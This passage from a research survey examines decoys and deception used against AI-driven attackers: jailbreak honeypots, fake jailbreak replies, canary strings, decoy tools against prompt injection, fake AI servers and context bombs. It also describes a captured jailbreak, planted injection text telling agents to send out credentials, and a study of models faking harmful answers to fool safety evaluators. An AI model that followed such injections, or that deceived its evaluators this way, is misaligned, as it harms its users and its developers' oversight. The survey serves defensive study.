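Across the four models, 34 attacks succeeded against HoneyTrap and 65 against the best earlier defence, a reduction of 48%. The larger reported reduction apparently includes comparisons with weaker defences. On the two GPT models, the difference is only two or three attacks, which could easily be chance. Another check weakens the claim that HoneyTrap always does best. When a different model judged the replies, it counted 7% of attacks as successful against HoneyTrap but only 2% against Self-Reminder, a short instruction that reminds the chatbot to behave responsibly. Human reviewers put the figures at 6% and 5%.

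The measure of misdirection is based on the chatbot's replies, not on what the attacker believed. A conversation with one vague reply counts as misleading even if the attacker noticed or got what he wanted two messages later. Up to 30 of the earlier defences' conversations also counted as misleading, although those defences were not designed to mislead anyone.

Li and colleagues also measured wasted effort by adding up the tokens, or pieces of words, in each conversation. They report the increase as 149% in one place and 19.8 times in another. A chatbot can probably raise this number by writing longer replies, and the Misdirection Controller is instructed to give excessive detail. The chatbot's owner pays for that text and for the other agents' work. In the tests, each exchange took 1.2 to 1.5 seconds, and the system handled about 20% fewer requests than GPT-4 alone. The time or money attackers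 spend before they give up would be a better measure of wasted effort.

The last test used "adaptive" attacks, which packed the whole attempt into one message. Between 2% and 17% of them succeeded, depending on the model and strategy. However, unlike Carlini, who designed his attack to defeat trapdoors, Li and colleagues did not write these prompts specifically to defeat HoneyTrap. An attacker who knew the design could ask for a detail he could check, or start a new conversation whenever the replies became vague. He could also time the replies, since HoneyTrap delays its answers to suspected attackers.

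Newer models have since replaced all the models in this test, as well as the GPT-4o that Wu and colleagues used. Newer chatbots may resist more of these attacks without help, but attackers can also use newer models to write better attacks. The results are therefore a poor guide to how much either system would help today.

### Pretending that the jailbreak worked

Zhao and colleagues proposed a more direct deception, called ProAct. When a chatbot refuses a request, a second model writes a harmless reply that looks like a successful jailbreak. A third model checks whether the reply is convincing and, if not, sends it back for improvement. An attacking program that classifies the reply as a success will stop.

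ProAct often worked. On one set of harmful requests, X-Teaming, the strongest multi-turn attack in the tests, succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-5-mini without ProAct and 29% with it. For GPT-OSS-20B, the rate fell from 100% to 9%. The gains were much smaller in other tests. On another set of requests, X-Teaming's success rate against Llama 3 (8B) fell only from 95% to 74%.

Many of the fake replies were harmless text in Morse code, emojis or a computer encoding, which was enough to fool the attacking program's judge. A person could decode the text and see that it was useless, and so could a program whose owner expected fakes. ProAct's protection therefore depends on attackers continuing to use judges that it can fool.

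The same deception can mislead the chatbot's developer. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) tested more than 80 models and found that, when given an explicit choice, many preferred faking a harmful answer to refusing. In the study, the fakes deceived every jailbreak judge that examined only the text, and more capable models generally wrote more convincing ones. A developer who counts successful jailbreaks with such a judge could conclude that a fairly safe model is dangerous. If she dismisses the successes as probable fakes, she may miss real jailbreaks.

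The researchers could recognise fake answers from the models' internal activations. On three models with 32 billion parameters, this method flagged more than 99% of the fake answers and fewer than 5% of answers to ordinary requests. Developers can use it on their own models, but outside testers usually cannot see the activations. In a small experiment with 50 harmful requests, the researchers showed that fake answers could confuse an automated attack, but they advised against encouraging models to give them because the behaviour might spread to other subjects and give developers a false sense of security.

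### Misleading innocent people

A bait question or a fake answer can attract attackers and may be hard for them to recognise as a decoy, and the owner can record every reply. But people also have legitimate reasons to talk to a chatbot, so the conversation fails the first of the four conditions for an informative decoy. The system must therefore estimate which users are hostile before it offers the bait.

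Suppose a service has a million conversations, of which 1,000 are hostile. If its detector flags 90% of the hostile conversations and 1% of the others, it will flag 900 hostile conversations and 9,990 innocent ones. If the service misleads the user in every flagged conversation, it will mislead about eleven innocent people for each attacker.

Bait questions could improve on this guess, but only if innocent people decline the bait. If 90% of the attackers among the suspects follow it and 1% of the innocent suspects do, 89% of those who follow it will be attackers. If 30% of the innocent suspects follow it, the share falls to 21%. The higher rate is plausible, because people tend to answer questions about subjects they have just raised. A novelist who asks about poisons may gladly accept the chatbot's offer to discuss which ones are hardest to detect. Wu and colleagues measured how often attackers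 followed the bait but not how often innocent users did, so we can't tell how much following the bait proves.

A bait question can also lead people to go further than they had planned, unlike a passive decoy server. Some users might ask about something dangerous because the chatbot suggested it.

The harm to an innocent user depends on the reply. A harmless follow-up question may only annoy her, and after a refusal she knows to look elsewhere. A vague answer wastes her time, and she doesn't learn why it was vague. A false answer can do much more damage. If a nurse asks what dose of a drug is fatal and gets a convincing but invented number, she may rely on it when treating a patient. ProAct increases this risk because it replaces refusals, and chatbots sometimes refuse reasonable requests.

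Neither ProAct's tests nor HoneyTrap's measured the effect on people whose honest questions resemble attacks. Zhao and colleagues found that ProAct did not lower scores on a test of following instructions about things such as format, but that test contains little that would trigger a refusal. HoneyTrap's harmless conversations covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and writing, and its average helpfulness scores ranged from 7.06 to 8.39. Li and colleagues did not report scores for the same models without HoneyTrap or how many harmless users received evasive answers. A useful test would include honest questions that resemble attacks, from people such as nurses, novelists and security researchers.

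Until such tests exist, a chatbot's owner could have it refuse suspicious requests openly and have someone review the records. She would learn less about attackers than she would from bait that worked, but the chatbot would not give anyone false information.

### Marked strings in hidden instructions

Other decoys for chatbots do not require a guess about the user. The company behind a chatbot usually gives it hidden instructions, called a system prompt, which may include business rules the company wants to keep private. The company can add a random string to these instructions and search every answer for it. A string of 16 random letters and digits is practically impossible to produce by chance, so if it appears in an answer, the chatbot has almost certainly repeated some of its instructions.

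The trap works only if the chatbot leaks the bait string along with its hidden instructions. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) tested this kind of trap in two security programs, Vigil and Rebuff. Both put the string before the instructions by default, but a chatbot may repeat the instructions without it. Vigil's check still missed leaks even after it was modified. The researchers then added an instruction to Rebuff's version about how the chatbot should treat the string, so that any leak would include it.

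A company could also search for the text of the instructions, which would catch leaks that omit the string. But both searches fail if an attacker gets the chatbot to disguise the instructions, for example by encoding them, so the absence of an alert proves little, as with other decoys. When there is an alert, it proves that instructions leaked, but the user may have asked about them out of curiosity rather than malice.

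The same trap can protect documents that a chatbot consults to answer questions. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) describes CanaryRAG, which looks for marked strings while the chatbot is still writing. It checks the text in blocks, joining each block to the previous one so that it can find a string split between them. The company could then stop the answer before the chatbot copies more of the document.

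AdvGuard, from *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), instead uses a trained classifier to check each message for attempts to extract the chatbot's instructions. This could stop a leak before it begins, but the classifier has to classify every harmless message too, so it can produce many more false alarms than a search for a random string.

### Tools that no honest task needs

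Decoys can also reveal prompt injection against AI agents. Suppose an agent that manages somebody's email opens a message containing hidden instructions to send the address book to a stranger. The user is innocent, so questioning her would not help. The defender can instead add a fake tool to the agent's tools. If no honest task needs the tool, a call to it suggests that somebody has hijacked the agent.

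*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a detector with five such tools, including "admin_shell" and "system_key_dump". The paper claims that a call to any of them identifies an attack with 100% precision, because no harmless request leads to such a call. Whether that is true depends on the tool's name, since an honest agent trying to repair a computer might well call "admin_shell". The detector also raises an alert, with slightly lower confidence, when a text mentions one of the names, which a programmer could do by asking what the tool is for.

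*AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) uses three fake tools with names that an agent working properly should avoid, such as "exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server". It also uses five fake credentials, such as a password and a key, and a list of approved values, which might, for example, limit payments to known accounts. Rassul and Rashid tested the system on four models in simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, with attacks in English, Kurdish, Arabic and a mixture of English and Kurdish.

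AgentShield detected 117 of 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini and all 125 on GPT-5-mini. It is unclear how Rassul and Rashid counted these successes, because elsewhere in the paper they report that GPT-5-mini, without AgentShield, obeyed none of the attacks in 512 runs. The decoys also deserve only part of the credit:

| Model | Alerts from fake tools | Alerts from the list of approved values |
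|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 15 | 120 |
| GPT-5-mini | 59 | 127 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0 | 105 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 106 |

The list of approved bank accounts produced 458 alerts, and the fake tools produced 82. The list is an ordinary access control and would work just as well without decoys. The fake credentials raised no alerts in these tests because the simulated agents did not open the files that would have contained them, but the credentials did catch some attacks aimed specifically at stealing them.

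The false alarm results are more encouraging. AgentShield raised no alerts when GPT-4o-mini completed 97 harmless tasks five times each. Rassul and Rashid calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 0.79%, and other kinds of tasks might produce more false alarms. But one detector they tried, which judges text, wrongly flagged 2.1% of harmless English prompts, 75% of Arabic ones and 97.5% of Kurdish ones. *Blue Teaming Function-Calling Agents* (2026) also found high false positive rates among defences for models that use tools. A fake tool avoids this problem because the defender only has to detect a call to it, whatever language the attacker used.

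Rassul and Rashid then tried 48 attacks by someone who knew something about the traps, repeating each in three languages. AgentShield caught all 43 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but missed five of 17 on Llama and two of 24 on DeepSeek. None succeeded against GPT-5-mini. In some prompts, the attacker warned the agent that a particular tool was a trap, but the agents still called fake tools 87 times in these tests. An agent may therefore call a decoy tool even when the attacker has recognised it.

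Making a decoy safe for honest agents still conflicts with making it attractive to hijacked ones. A decoy tool whose name openly describes a crime will rarely cause a false alarm, but an attacker who sees the list of tools can easily recognise it. A more believable name would make the decoy harder to recognise, but honest agents would call it more often.

A careful attacker may not need a fake tool. Rassul and Rashid acknowledge that AgentShield misses attacks that use only real tools and approved values. For example, if hidden instructions tell the agent to email a false invoice to a colleague on the approved list, none of the traps raises an alert.

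## What do decoy AI servers record, and can the records be trusted?

AgentShield's fake tools sit inside an agent that does real work. A defender can also copy the network honeypot more directly by setting up an entire fake AI service that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Unlike a defender who relies on trapdoor detectors or chatbots with bait questions, this defender doesn't have to pick out a few attackers among thousands of customers.

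*Using honeypots in a decentralized framework to defend against adversarial machine-learning attacks* (Younis, 2021) proposed such decoys for companies that sell a model's answers over the internet. The thesis dates from 2017 and 2018, and Younis and Ali Miri published a chapter under the same title in 2019. The proposed defense is against black-box attackers, who train a substitute on the model's answers and use it to make adversarial examples. Younis wanted to surround the real service with high-interaction honeypots and use honeytokens to draw the attacker to a decoy model. The attacker would then waste computing power on labels that reveal little about the real model.

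The decoys that security companies run today mostly imitate language model services, and attackers approach them for other reasons.

### How a fake AI server works

Attackers look for several kinds of AI service. A model server runs a language model on its owner's computers. Ollama, a popular program for this, listens on port 11434 and requires no password by default. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores* (2026) reports that early that year SentinelLabs and Censys found 175,000 Ollama servers that anyone on the internet could reach. A gateway, such as LiteLLM, passes requests to models that a company pays for, so it holds the keys to those accounts. A tool server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for language models to find and call outside tools such as a database search.

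A basic decoy listens where the real program would, returns plausible names when asked for its list of models, and stores everything it receives. Most AI tools accept requests in OpenAI's format, so one decoy can attract scanners looking for any of them. The security company Cobalt designed its decoy to show which companies' keys attackers try, whether they look for hidden instructions and whether they discover any tools. A decoy's owner can also plant a fake cloud key and wait for someone to use it elsewhere.

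The harder decision is how to answer a prompt. A decoy that always returns the same sentence will not fool anyone for long. A real model would hold an attacker's attention, but the owner would have to pay to run it, and it might help the attacker harm someone else. Between March and May 2026, three operators took control of exposed Ollama and LiteLLM services that the security company Zenity was watching. According to Infobae, one of them sent a 140,000-character message that loaded an attack program called Strix and aimed it at a working French auction site.

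Such long messages are the main advantage of these decoys. A language model server normally keeps no state between requests, so the attacker's program has to send its instructions, the conversation so far and a description of every tool each time. Stoll needed months of printouts to learn what his intruder wanted, but an attacker using a decoy model may send a complete plan in the first request.

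### Attackers who want somebody else's model

In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec ran a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), the decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most senders were looking for model servers, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed configuration files. One sent the full instructions of an AI agent built for attacks.

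The agent had no model of its own, so it looked for one that somebody had left open and used it to plan break-ins, while the model's owner paid for the computing. This is a form of LLMjacking, the use of someone else's language model server or key without permission. The request described about 74 tools for tasks such as scanning the internet, breaking into web applications, copying databases and controlling a botnet. In a mode the operators called "Skynet", the agent could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

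The operators included a jailbreak in case they reached a commercial model that would refuse. In it, they described reading passwords and keys as ordinary programming work, told the model to play a companion devoted to the operator, and banned words such as "illegal" from some of the model's replies. A day later, the decoy received a request from another address to decode a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner. The decoy recorded both requests without running them.

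Symantec therefore learned what the agent was supposed to do without seeing it do any of those things. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec's report does not give the number of attackers or victims.

Amazon's decoys captured similar material that autumn. CJ Moses reported on the company's security blog that, from 3 October to 5 November, AI agents sent the decoys requests containing the agents' working memory from criminal campaigns. The agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source program for testing network security. According to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the agents in the main campaign stole keys to AI services, tested them and added the working ones to a shared pool, which they used to pay for the language models that helped them find more keys.

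The captured memory listed hundreds of targets, but Amazon warned that the agents had not necessarily broken into all of them. Because language models sometimes produce false reports of success, an agent's notes are weaker evidence than a record of its actions.

### The MadPot study

MadPot, the decoy network of Amazon Web Services (AWS), has tens of thousands of sensors and records almost two billion interactions a day. AWS presented a study of twelve months of this data in December 2026. According to Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026), attempts to exploit known flaws in widely used AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. More than 70% of the AI exploits that MadPot caught in 2026 had never appeared in its data.

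The median time before a new sensor received its first AI exploit fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. Computertrends calls this the time to first contact, but Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) explains that only an attempt to exploit AI software counts. Ordinary scanners tend to arrive much sooner. AWS's *Real-time malware defense* says that attackers discover potentially vulnerable systems within 90 seconds.

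Press accounts of the study give total attempts, so the ninefold rise is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the sensors imitated AI software in each quarter. If AWS had tripled their number, attempts per decoy would have risen only about threefold. The accounts also report that attempts on all other technologies rose by about 80%, which makes general growth in attacks an unlikely explanation for most of the increase. AWS also has a commercial interest in the subject. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) notes that the company used the occasion to promote its own security products.

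### Was the intruder an AI agent?

One MadPot sensor imitated an MCP server with tools for obtaining cloud credentials and running commands. A visitor asked for the list of tools and, within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions, correctly used the tool that gave out decoy credentials. The visitor tested the credentials within ten seconds and soon opened another connection to the machine.

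It took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, or about one every eight seconds, with no syntax errors. It created scheduled tasks to keep its access open, listed the storage areas and user accounts, and asked for a key to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. It also tried five ways to copy out fake data that AWS had created, changing its approach after each failure.

AWS concluded with moderate confidence that the visitor was an autonomous AI agent. It argued that a person would have needed hours to understand the tools, which had no public documentation, and would probably have mistyped something. A fixed script could have worked as quickly but would not have been able to call unfamiliar tools. The timing also suggested some kind of deliberation, because the visitor paused for 30 to 68 seconds when it changed strategy, while about a quarter of its actions came within half a second of the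 previous one.

This argument is reasonable, but it relies entirely on behaviour. MCP servers describe their tools in a standard format that any program can read, so a script could search the list for a word such as "credentials" and fill in the required fields. A response in 348 milliseconds is fast even for many language models, and the actions half a second apart may have come from a prepared list of commands. A person might also have supervised an agent and chosen its next approach during the long pauses. Even if the visitor was an agent acting alone, its behaviour does not show whether a thief or a researcher testing a new tool was running it.

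Hidden instructions can provide more direct evidence, because a language model may obey text that a script would ignore. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, combined such instructions with measurements of response time and found eight potential AI agents among 8,130,731 recorded attacks. If agents are still that rare, an unusual script is a serious alternative explanation. But agents have probably become much more common since then, which makes AWS's conclusion more plausible.

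### Thefts in the field and attacks in the laboratory

Most of the attackers in these records were trying to steal credentials or computing power. Researchers left another MCP decoy open without a password from May to July 2026. AlienVault OTX's *AI-Native security platform* reports that 24 visitors exploited it, 19 of whom were looking for credentials. Someone later used three of the stolen credentials against a working AWS account, two of them for LLMjacking.

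Investigations of real break-ins show the same motive. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated several cases of LLMjacking in 2026. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that fraudulent charges sometimes exceeded $100,000 in a day and reached $1 million in the worst cases. Those victims were not decoys, so the thefts are clearly not just a product of how researchers set up their sensors.

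The decoys have also recorded some attacks on language models themselves. Symantec captured a jailbreak in use, and in August 2026 an intruder tried to put false tool descriptions on a MadPot server. The descriptions contained hidden instructions for any connecting agent to send its credentials to an outside server, write ransomware or ignore its safety rules. This was an attempt at prompt injection, but AWS thought the intruder was only testing the method. The intruder never registered the descriptions on the server, and no agent loaded them.

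These operators don't describe any attacks that use adversarial examples, which is unsurprising. An attacker gains little by fooling a fake image classifier that protects nothing, and anyone with a copy of the real model can search for adversarial examples entirely on their own computer. Younis's decoys would face attackers without a copy, but the images those attackers sent could look like ordinary requests. Decoys that pose as language model servers can't show whether his design would work.

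### How many attackers are there?

The number of requests is a poor measure of the number of attackers. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet traffic, recorded 91,403 attack sessions on decoy Ollama servers between October 2025 and January 2026. Hackread's *Hackers Launch Over 91,000 Attacks on AI Systems Using Fake Ollama Servers* attributes 80,469 of them (88%) to two addresses, which were used over eleven days to find out which models could be reached. Counting addresses can also mislead, since one attacker can use hundreds of them.

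Many visitors do nothing harmful. About 1,000 sources reached the MCP decoy that was open from May to July. Of these, 596 used the protocol, and only the 24 mentioned above, about 2.4% of all sources, went on to exploit the server. The rest may have included criminals making lists of targets, but also search engines and researchers who scan the whole internet. Contact with a decoy on a public address is much weaker evidence of an attack than contact with one inside a company's network, where an outsider has already had to get past other defences.

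Results also depend on when and where an experiment runs. GreyNoise found no evidence of targeted attacks on its own decoy MCP servers. In the later study, activity on the MCP decoy increased from 39 tool calls in May to 877 by mid-July. Attackers may have become interested in the meantime, or the decoys may have differed in how attractive they were.

Decoy AI servers can also receive requests from innocent people. SANS ISC's *The Coding-Agent Trap* describes a decoy that somebody had found and added to a supply of "free" language models. It then received a real programming session, including the user's history, the output of file commands and a list of the tools on the user's machine. The user had presumably chosen a free service without knowing where the requests went.

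This breaks the first of the four conditions for an informative decoy, because someone was trying to use the decoy for honest work. It can easily happen again, since criminals also resell access to stolen models. An operator who counted every prompt as an attack would record a buyer of that access as an attacker and might store a stranger's private files.

### Detectors that learn from decoys

AWS uses MadPot's records to protect its customers. AI models search these records and other data about traffic on AWS's network for new methods of attack, and AWS automatically turns the findings into signatures. A signature is a pattern that a detector looks for in traffic, such as a string of characters that appears in every copy of a worm. Decoys can supply these patterns early. On 17 October 2026, MadPot recorded an attempt to exploit two flaws in the programming language PHP that became public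 four days later.

In *Honeycomb* (2004), Kreibich and Crowcroft added a signature generator to Honeyd, Provos's program for simulating many computers. Their system compared the messages that reached the honeypot and looked for the longest string they shared. In 24 hours on an ordinary cable internet connection, it produced precise signatures for two worms, Slammer and CodeRed II, without help from a human analyst.

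A worm can avoid such a signature by encoding itself differently in each copy, so that no long string stays the same. But some short strings usually have to remain, because the exploit needs them. *Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2005) looked for these strings by comparing suspicious traffic, which could come from a honeypot, with harmless traffic. One of its methods listed the strings that all the suspicious samples shared and flagged any new message that contained all of them.

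Spam filters can learn in much the same way. A spam trap is an email address that nobody uses, placed where programs that collect addresses will find it. Almost anything sent to it is spam, so it gives the filter a steady supply of reliable examples of spam.

### Teaching a detector the wrong signature

However, the attacker writes those examples. *Paragraph* (2006), by Newsome and colleagues, showed that an attacker can use this control to spoil the learning even if every example is a real, correctly labeled attack. A honeypot keeps harmless traffic out of the examples, but that doesn't solve this problem.

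Suppose a worm needs two particular strings to break into an AI gateway. Its author also invents 20 meaningless strings and includes each in any given copy with a probability of 90%. A decoy captures ten copies. Each meaningless string has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, chance of appearing in all ten, so the learner will put about seven of them in the signature along with the two that matter. The detector now requires all nine strings, so it misses any later copy that lacks one of the seven, although that copy is just as dangerous.

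In general, a meaningless string lets a new copy escape if it was in all *n* captured copies and is missing from the new one. With *k* such strings, each included with probability *p*, the share of later copies that the detector misses is

1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ(1 − *p*))ᵏ.

| Copies captured before learning | Later copies missed, 20 strings at 90% | Later copies missed, 200 strings at 99% |
|---|---|---|
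| 10 | 51% | 84% |
| 50 | 1% | 70% |
| 500 | Less than 0.1% | 1% |

The signature improves as the decoys capture more copies of the worm, so the worm's author gains only temporary protection, though that may be enough if the worm spreads fast.

Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues attacked Polygraph differently in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* (2006). Their worm sent fake attacks along with the real ones. The fakes lacked the strings the exploit needed but shared other strings with the real attacks, which led Polygraph to learn the wrong features. Earlier tests had suggested Polygraph could tolerate accidental noise in 80% of its suspicious samples. When the noise was designed to mislead it, 50% was enough to stop it from reliably producing useful signatures.

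An attacker might instead want the detector to block honest users. Anyone who knows a spam trap's address could subscribe it to a company's newsletter, and the filter might learn to treat the newsletter as spam. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested a broader version of this attack in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). They sent spam full of ordinary words, which the filter learned to associate with spam. Controlling 1% of the training messages was enough to make the filter useless.

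Defenders can catch some of these errors by testing each new signature on traffic they know is harmless. This would probably reveal a rule that blocked a popular newsletter, but not the nine-string signature, which misses attacks without causing false alarms. To catch that kind of error, defenders need to test the signature on new attacks that weren't used to learn it, preferably from several independent decoys. AWS's use of other traffic data should make poisoning harder, because an attacker would have to mislead more than the decoys. But the faster a company turns records into rules, the less time anyone has to notice problems.

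### The attackers who stay away

Even records that nobody has tampered with give a distorted picture, because they cover only attackers who touched a decoy. They miss careful intruders who recognise a honeypot and leave. They also miss attackers who want one particular company's model, who have no reason to scan the whole internet and so will probably never touch a public decoy.

Suppose 80 careless attackers and 20 careful ones are active, and a decoy records half of the careless ones but only 5% of the careful ones. The records will then contain 40 careless attackers and one careful one. Careful attackers make up 20% of active attackers but only about 2% of those recorded. If the number of careful attackers, who are more dangerous, doubles to 40, the records will contain only one more attacker, and a researcher would see almost no change.

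This bias probably affects what we know about AI agents. Google's threat analysts found that the attack frameworks in use in 2026 "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traces in traffic and code that make them easier to catch. The agents that send their entire memory to a fake server are likely to be among the least cautious, so a detector trained on them will mostly learn how incautious agents behave. Google expects later agents to be stealthier. If they also learn to avoid decoys, recorded attacks could fall while successful attacks rise.

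Investigations of real break-ins can correct some of this bias, since they include intruders who never touched a decoy. But they leave out break-ins that the victim has not noticed.

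## Do AI agents that break into networks fall for decoys?

Public decoys record only the AI agents that touch them. In a laboratory, researchers also know about every decoy that an agent passes by.

Like Berferd and the Tularosa red-teamers, an AI agent doesn't know the network it has broken into, so it can mistake a fake server for a real one. Whatever the agent reads there also becomes input to its language model, so a defender can plant text that exploits the model's weaknesses, such as a tendency to obey hidden instructions or training that makes it refuse certain subjects.

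### Traps in a questionnaire

The most widely quoted figures come from Horizon3, a company that sells automated hacking tests. In *Hacking the Hackers*, Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026) showed 21 language models 174 extracts from imaginary systems, such as file listings and web traffic. Some lines were harmless, some contained a real weakness and some were bait. The models marked the lines they would attack and the lines they took for traps. They gave 10,962 answers in total, which is three per model for each extract.

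The human results in Horizon3's comparison all came from 47 participants in an earlier study by Kahlhofer and colleagues, which had developed the questionnaire.

| | 21 AI models | 47 people |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the bait for attack | 78.5% | 37% |
| Found the real weaknesses | 77.6% | 44% |
| Effect of bait on attacks against real weaknesses | No significant effect | 22% fewer |

Horizon3's chief executive, Snehal Antani, gave a higher figure in an interview with Alex Kantrowitz that Horizon3 sponsored. He said that AI clicks on decoys 92% of the time and an expert human 37%. In his company's results, 92% is the rate for the four models that fell for decoys most often, and the lowest rate was 61%. According to *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026), nobody in the study clicked on anything, and the human participants were a mix of professionals and players of hacking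 contests.

The models often identified the bait and marked it for attack anyway. When a model's written reasoning mentioned a possible trap, it went on to attack 73.4% of the time and avoided the trap 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, noticed a suspiciously old version of a web server, considered whether it might be a honeypot, and decided it was worth probing. Models that mentioned traps more often were no less likely to attack them (correlation 0.08).

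Marking bait may be less foolish than it sounds. An attacker in Pawlick and Zhu's game loses 22 points by striking a honeypot, but a model that marks bait on a questionnaire loses nothing, so it has little reason to skip anything that might be real. The models also found far more real weaknesses than the people did. If they marked more lines of every kind, that would explain part of both differences.

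In *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) points out other limits of the study. Each model received one fixed prompt and answered in a single turn, without tools or memory. The study therefore measured a model's initial choice of target, and an agent carrying out an attack might behave differently.

### Decoys on the path and beside it

In *Optional Traps*, independent researcher Ghifiardi (2026) gave agents an imitation records service with a real flaw, a debugging page that revealed the key to the records. He first placed decoys elsewhere on the service, including a backup file with a false key. A small model with 9.7 billion parameters ignored them all, read the real key from the debugging page and copied the records in six requests. He ran each version of the test only once, but it shows that an agent with a working route may have no reason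 to explore.

He then put a false key on the debugging page itself and ran 60 sessions with an even smaller model, 20 under each of three conditions.

| Debugging page | Sessions in which the agent copied the records | Sessions in which the agent was blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals the real key | 20 | 0 |
| Removed | 0 | 0 |
| Reveals a false key | 0 | 19 |

Removing the page protected the records as well as replacing the key with bait. The false key also triggered an alert, which the service used to block the agent's further requests for 15 minutes. Few studies of decoys test removal alone, as in the middle row. Without that test, a reader might credit the bait with all the protection in the last row. However, the models were small, and Ghifiardi told them where to look in these sessions.

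Owners can only remove flaws that they know about. At Soongsil University in South Korea, Roh, Ryu and colleagues tested a defence against attacks on unknown flaws (*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, 2026). Before an attack, a language model reads an application's code, predicts where attackers will strike, and plans decoy pages and keys. A program called a router then monitors each visitor. If a visitor touches a decoy or attacks one of the predicted places, the router sends all their later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

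The researchers tested this on web applications with known flaws, but did not describe the flaws to the attackers. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, the open-source program behind the agents that sent their working memory to Amazon's decoys.

| Attacker and tasks | Real applications compromised, no defence | Real applications compromised, with decoys and router |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 tasks used to design the defence | 26 | 5 |
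| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

Nine of ARTEX's 40 runs against the defended applications were invalid, so the zero in the second row is based on 31 runs. In about half of its runs against the defence, ARTEX successfully attacked the copy instead of the real application. The agent also reported planted secrets as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks. In five of those, it warned that something else was a decoy.

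These results can't show how much the bait contributed, because the router could also identify an attacker from an ordinary attack on a predicted weak point. The router could easily tell visitors apart because each had a separate connection. On the internet, it would treat an attacker who changed address as a new visitor.

Roh and colleagues also cite two other defences that lead agents towards decoys but leave the real weakness within reach. AgentTrap lowered the success rate of attacks only from 95.8% to 79.2%. AgentSnare builds decoys during the attack, and with it no agent exploited any of 15 real targets in three attempts. Decoys can evidently work even when the real weakness is still reachable, but the agent has to prefer them.

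### Context bombs

In July 2026, Tracebit, which sells decoys for cloud services, tried to use AI agents' safety training to stop them. It put a "context bomb" inside a fake secret. A context bomb is a short text on a subject that developers train language models to refuse. Once an agent reads the text, its model may refuse to continue.

Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks* describes 152 runs with five models in a mock-up of a company's Amazon cloud account that had ten possible attack paths. Agents completed at least one path in 91% of the runs without a context bomb and 15% of those with one. Opus 4.8 gained full control of the account in 93% of its runs without a bomb and in none of its runs with one. Kimi K2.6 was the least affected but also the worst at gaining control.

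The choice of text depended on the model. Western models reliably stopped at text about dangerous biology, and Chinese models reliably stopped at Chinese-language text about politically sensitive subjects, at least when Tracebit accessed them through Chinese providers. Every protected run triggered an alert, so the defender would have known about the intruder even when the text failed to stop it.

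The clean environment contained no decoys at all. An ordinary false secret might also have distracted some agents, so the test can't isolate the effect of the text. Tracebit also did not test models stripped of their safety training. Schneier (2026) introduced the method in *Prompt Injections for Defense* with the words "This seems to work".

If a context bomb stops an agent, the attacker could switch to a more permissive model, or download a model and remove its safety training. Check Point, a security company, examined ten ARTEX installations whose owners had left their databases exposed. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that most of the models in them were Chinese. Safety refusals appeared only with Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and the operator then switched to more permissive models. But many of these operators set a goal and then hardly intervened.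 In one campaign, agents exchanged 400,791 messages without any further instruction, so an agent that stopped might stay stopped for some time.

Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (October 2026) reports a larger test, with seven models and 773 runs. By then Tracebit was also using "context bomb" for traps that mislead an agent without making it refuse. The clean environment now contained ordinary decoys, which makes the comparison fairer. Agents reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs without the new traps, and in 13 of 70 with all nine kinds of trap together.

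One trap was a false security report that labelled real targets as decoys. When it was the only trap, four of the models succeeded in 2 of 40 runs, down from 39 of 40. This is much stronger evidence for fake honeypots than Rowe and colleagues obtained from human attackers. The owner didn't have to alter the real systems, but would have to make sure that new employees didn't believe the report too.

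Another trap gave the agent encrypted data to crack. This raised the average time that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, took to reach its first objective from four minutes to 31, but the model still succeeded in all ten runs. The delay helps only if somebody responds to the alert in time.

Tracebit's October results exclude runs in which a model refused or its provider blocked it, so they don't show whether newer models still stop when they encounter the kind of text Tracebit used in July.

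### Identifying an AI intruder

A defender who wants to use traps made for language models first needs to know whether the intruder is a language model. Reworr and Volkov planted hidden instructions and also measured reply times, because a person could follow the instructions too but would usually take longer to read them and type an answer.

The eight potential agents were about one in a million of the recorded attacks. A test that wrongly flagged one in a million ordinary attacks would also have produced about eight false positives, so it makes sense to require both signs. The honeypot has since recorded more than 16.6 million interactions.

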